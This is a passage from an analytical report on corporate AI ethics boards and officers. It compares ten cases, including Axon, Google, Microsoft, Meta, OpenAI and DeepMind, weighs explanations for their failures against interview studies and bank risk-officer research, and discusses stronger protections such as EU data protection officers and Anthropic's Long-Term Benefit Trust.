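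| Axon's ethics board | Axon, then existing members | During development, until the school drone | No | Yes, on announced products | Not stated | Nine members resigned and Axon replaced it |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team | Microsoft | Before release | Yes | Microsoft decides | Microsoft | Still operating |
| IBM's ethics board | IBM | Before approval of riskier projects | Apparently | IBM decides | IBM | Still operating under a new name |
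| Meta's risk reviewers | Meta | Before launch | Yes | Meta decides | Meta | Meta planned to automate most reviews |
| OpenAI's head of ethics | OpenAI | Not known | Not known | Not known | OpenAI | Left in July 2026, with no successor by August |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | After the decision to build adult mode | No | No stated right | Not stated | Six of eight members still listed in June 2026 |
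| Chinese companies' committees | Not specified | Before a risky project starts | Yes, by law | Only with permission | Not specified | Compulsory, with no public results yet |

Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and several are famous only because something went wrong, but they can still be evidence against an explanation. If people blame one body's failure on a missing feature, and another body had that feature and failed anyway, the feature's absence cannot be the whole reason.

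### Explanations of failure

Critics most often blame the failures on a lack of binding power. That explanation fits Axon's police drone and OpenAI's adult mode, because both companies were free to carry on after their advisers objected. It fits Meta least, because teams there needed the risk reviewers' approval before a launch, and the company still planned to hand most of the assessments to software. A company that grants a veto voluntarily can usually take it back. Advice without a veto has also worked at times. DeepMind Health put its new hospital contracts online after its reviewers urged it to, and Axon withdrew a tool for collecting social media data when its board objected.

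Late consultation is a good explanation for the failure over the school drone, on which Axon's board had two days to comment. But the same board had spent a year reviewing the earlier police drone, and Axon still announced a more ambitious drone soon after the board voted against the pilot. Early review makes a product easier to change, but only helps if the company is willing to change it.

A body may also fail because its members depend on the managers whose work they review. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticised language models while working for executives who were promoting the technology. This explanation fits DeepMind Health's review panel least well, because the panel closed in a reorganisation even though none of its members worked for the company, they controlled their own budget, and they could speak to the press. The panel still existed only for as long as the company wanted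 it. Voluntary bodies that have survived depend on their companies in the same way, so this dependence cannot explain why some lasted longer than others.

Disputed membership explains only the end of Google's external council. The eight members of OpenAI's council were specialists in relevant fields and reportedly all agreed about adult mode, but the company kept working on it for about two months.

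Secrecy harmed Gebru, who could not properly answer her reviewers because Google refused to name them. But Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team works almost entirely in private, and Microsoft says its review led it to refuse to sell face recognition to a California police force. Secrecy is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers succeed inside a company, although it makes their success very hard to judge from outside.

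How much a company stood to lose by following the advice may explain more than any of these. Microsoft lost one police contract, and Axon had no staff working on face matching when it agreed not to sell it. Google had far more at stake with language models, as did Microsoft with OpenAI's models. But this explanation also has a case that fits it poorly. Google's Ethical AI team, which had no veto, helped persuade the company to restrict its face recognition service and let competitors take the sales.

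### What people who do this work report

News reports concentrate on disputes, so interviews about ordinary working life are a useful check on them. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) drew on their observations of the industry and on interviews with 17 people at well-known companies, each with more than 1,000 employees. Most of the interviewees had some official responsibility for ethics.

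The researchers found that these "ethics owners" had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: technology can solve social problems, the most talented people should design the solutions, and the market will reward the best ones. An ethics owner who needs the engineers' help therefore offers them something familiar, such as a checklist or a program that measures bias. The risk is that the engineers complete the checklist and consider the matter closed. Ethics owners also tended to limit themselves to what they thought the market would allow. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

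For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most commonly, their organisations acted only under pressure from journalists or regulators. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use. The researchers also held a workshop where 13 small groups considered how to improve an imaginary AI company, which led to a recommendation that people at several levels of an organisation should be able to veto a project.

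An official post does not necessarily bring authority. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They found three main obstacles:

- **Launches.** Product managers controlled the time and the money, and their teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and had a launch date.
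- **Targets.** Companies judged employees by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. Someone who prevented a harm had no comparable number to show for it.
- **Reorganisations.** Ethics staff relied on personal relationships with engineers, which the frequent reshuffles broke up. One intern's team had three different bosses in three months.

Reorganisation probably deserves more attention as a cause of failure. It ended DeepMind Health's panel and broke up Meta's Responsible AI team, and nobody had to reject the reviewers' advice in either case.

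Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised racial bias in the company's algorithms several times. Another interviewee had started the ethics work at his company and left because he expected to become its whistle-blower, with no protection.

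*Minimum Viable Ethics*, which drew on interviews with 26 people in the United States, separates measuring a problem from fixing it. Ethics staff had much more control over measuring, because it does not interfere with a product team's other goals. Fixes often do, and the product team then had the final say. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, remembered the instructions before an important launch, which were that the ethics staff had three months and that it didn't matter what they found.

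The interviewees made progress when they could present a problem as a legal risk, a fault in the product or a public relations crisis. One said that if one lawyer called a change a legal requirement, that could override any amount of disagreement among executives. But a product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if the fix would seriously harm the product and there was no legal risk in the near future. In the invented hiring case, an officer could therefore probably get people to listen to concerns about discrimination against women, which is illegal. It would be harder to interest the product team in whether the company should rank people at all.

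Some of these interviewees did not want more power. They saw their job as giving product managers accurate information, and thought the managers should make the final decision because managers also had to consider cost and usefulness. This is a reasonable objection to the veto that Rakova's workshop recommended. Its participants had chosen to attend because they were interested in responsible AI, so they were likely to favour giving it more authority.

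Conditions have improved in some ways since the earliest interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness tests usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found more dedicated posts, more routine testing and better records, and some employees' performance targets now include documentation. But more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Start-ups had the most trouble supporting it. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, which might have inclined them to see progress, but they describe the problems at least as fully as the progress.

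So many similar findings are good evidence that ethics staff often lack authority and time. They are weaker evidence than 161 independent measurements would be, because most of the studies relied on interviews, typically with a few dozen people. Only nine of the studies included anyone in Asia, so they provide little evidence about how China's committees will work. Interviewees also tend to describe arguments they lost, and they may not know or accept a manager's reasons for rejecting their advice.

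### The missing evidence on harm

There is no quantitative evidence that an AI ethics officer or board reduces harm. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most recorded what people in the industry thought or did. Computer Weekly mentions companies that audit the ethics of their AI and report more than double the return on investment of those that do not. That figure measures profit rather than harm, and successful companies may have more money to spend on audits.

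Harm is difficult to count. Suppose a company with an ethics officer finds 12 biased products in a year, and a similar company without one finds three. The officer may have found faults that the other company missed, so the company with more known faults could be the safer one. To find out, researchers would have to test both companies' products in the same way and know what the first company would have released without the officer. Even ethics teams that get a product changed find it hard to show what harm they prevented, according to *Minimum Viable Ethics*.

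Banks are the closest parallel with good data. After the financial crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law to test whether these arrangements made banks safer. It covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

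One comparison was between banks that the law had forced to add a committee or an officer and banks that already had one. If risk fell by the same amount in both groups, the new committees and officers could not be the reason. The other comparison was between banks just above the law's size limits and otherwise similar banks just below them, to which the law did not apply.

Neither comparison showed that committees or officers reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that officers increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but other parts of the law or changes in the economy could explain that. The researchers could not check whether each officer had the expertise and reporting line that the law required, so some appointments may have been nominal.

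Balasubramanyan and colleagues discuss an earlier, more encouraging study by Ellul and Yerramilli, which found that banks with strong, independent risk management took less risk. The two findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of a bank's risk management, including its directors' financial expertise and how often they met, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mainly checked whether a committee or an officer existed. This suggests that counting AI ethics officers and boards would reveal little about safety.

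An officer might even make a company less careful. According to the University of Toronto, Kim Pernell and colleagues examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those with a chief risk officer made more use of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, but not of the safer, traditional kinds. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a paper on the same research, suggests two reasons. Risk experts had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given risk, which made the derivatives attractive. And once a bank had appointed someone to look after risk, other managers may have felt free to worry less about it.

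The banks that appointed these officers may already have been planning to take more risk, so the officers may not have caused the increase. Many Canadian banks also had chief risk officers and avoided most of the trouble. But some people in AI companies seem to have a similar attitude. Some of the product managers interviewed for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) had done little about responsible AI themselves because they believed other teams were handling it. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Sweidan saw this danger in making a single officer responsible for ethics.

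An AI ethics officer has fewer natural allies among a company's owners than a bank's risk officer does. A bank's shareholders lose money when it takes too much risk, but a company that sells a biased hiring program may make a profit while job applicants bear the loss.

### Advice that companies follow

Advisory boards told Frank Buytendijk of Gartner that companies essentially never ignore their recommendations, Computer Weekly reported. If their experience is typical, the failures at Google and Axon are exceptions, and a board does not need a veto.

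Selection effects could make the boards look better than they are. Buytendijk could not ask boards that had already closed. He also favours boards to which managers bring their dilemmas voluntarily, and a manager who asks for advice is more likely to take it. If a company has 100 risky projects, and its managers bring 20 to the board and follow the advice on all of them, the board can truthfully say that nobody ever ignores its advice, although it has not seen the other 80.

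Ali and colleagues report a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that the organisations they audited did not carry out. This contradicts Buytendijk less directly than it seems to, because an auditor who had made 50 recommendations and seen one ignored would be counted in the 80%. Auditors also look for faults that a company may not have wanted to know about, whereas an advisory board often helps with a question the company has chosen to ask.

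Selection bias can also make ethics bodies look worse than they are. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch. If an officer persuades a team to drop a harmful idea in its first week, no one is harmed and the press has nothing to report. Companies therefore study one another's scandals but learn little from one another's good decisions.

DeepMind may have had this kind of quiet success. According to Schuett and colleagues, its Institutional Review Committee, which oversees the company's human rights policy, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. The committee is much less well known than Google's external council, which never gave any advice.

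Some failures also go unreported. The hospital algorithm was in use for years before outside researchers noticed that it ranked Black patients too low, and other products may have faults that nobody has found. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the public record makes ethics bodies look weaker or stronger than they are.

The interview samples may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many refused because of secrecy agreements or their employers' lawyers. Those who refused might have had the worst stories, or they might have been content with their jobs and had no reason to take a risk. Rakova and colleagues found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar opinions. It would be fairer to pick projects at random when they begin and record what the reviewers advised and what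 the company did. Only the companies have the files to do this, unless a regulator demands them.

### Stronger protections and their limits

Companies had ethics and privacy officers long before they had AI ethics officers. A 1999 analysis of ethics practices at large American companies in the Fortune 1000 found that central principles were not enough and that managers throughout a company had to put them into practice. Rakova and colleagues cite this analysis alongside research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended getting privacy onto the directors' agenda and having a specialist who works across departments. Bamberger and Mulligan also thought vague privacy laws could be useful, because companies had to rely on their privacy officers' judgement, which gave the officers more freedom and influence.

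*Minimum Viable Ethics* discusses the work of the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who is far more pessimistic. He argues that vague laws let companies decide what compliance means. For example, EU law allows a company to process personal data for its "legitimate interests", a phrase its lawyers can interpret broadly. He also argues that companies' privacy staff end up serving the business. Courts and regulators may then accept a company's policies and paperwork as proof that it protects people.

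Bamberger and Mulligan agree with Waldman that a vague law gives power to whoever interprets it, but they disagree about whose interests that person will serve. An officer whom managers can overrule or dismiss is more likely to interpret the law in their favour, so the officer's independence matters most where the rules are least clear. This is especially true of AI ethics, which has few settled rules.

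EU law gives data protection officers independence by protecting them from instructions about their work and from dismissal for doing it. Similar protection would have made it harder for Google to dismiss Gebru and Mitchell for their criticism. But the protection covers only an officer's official work. Google said it dismissed Mitchell for taking confidential files, and a protected officer accused of the same thing would still have to argue about whether that was the real reason. Data protection officers also have no veto, so a company can hear their advice and release the product anyway.

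There is some evidence that privacy law has changed what people in the industry pay attention to. Deng and colleagues found four studies that asked practitioners to rank ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. They think regulation is a large part of the reason. A law on AI ethics might have a similar effect, but it could also narrow the range of concerns that get attention. People interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that legal compliance had taken over much of their teams' work and left less time for matters such as explaining decisions to users.

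Anthropic has placed outsiders above management. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors and advises its leaders on the risks and social effects of AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). No ethics body in the ten cases had a comparable power. The directors can replace a chief executive who ignores a serious warning, whereas the most Axon's board members could do was resign.

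The trust's power is indirect, though. It chooses directors, who oversee the executives, but the executives decide what to tell the directors. A trustee who objected to a particular product would have to persuade directors who also have duties to the company. The trust is therefore better suited to a long dispute about the company's direction than to a faulty product due for release next week. Its effect on any particular release is not publicly known.

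The trust is also not fully separate from management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined it in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with the executives they help to oversee. Sara Johansen's move from OpenAI's council to its staff raises the same problem. Anthropic could reduce the problem by making trustees wait a few years before taking a job at the company.

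In October 2026 Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the trust. He had recently stepped down as an adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he had helped secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's. That experience should help him understand the company's customers, but it also involved him in one of its commercial relationships.
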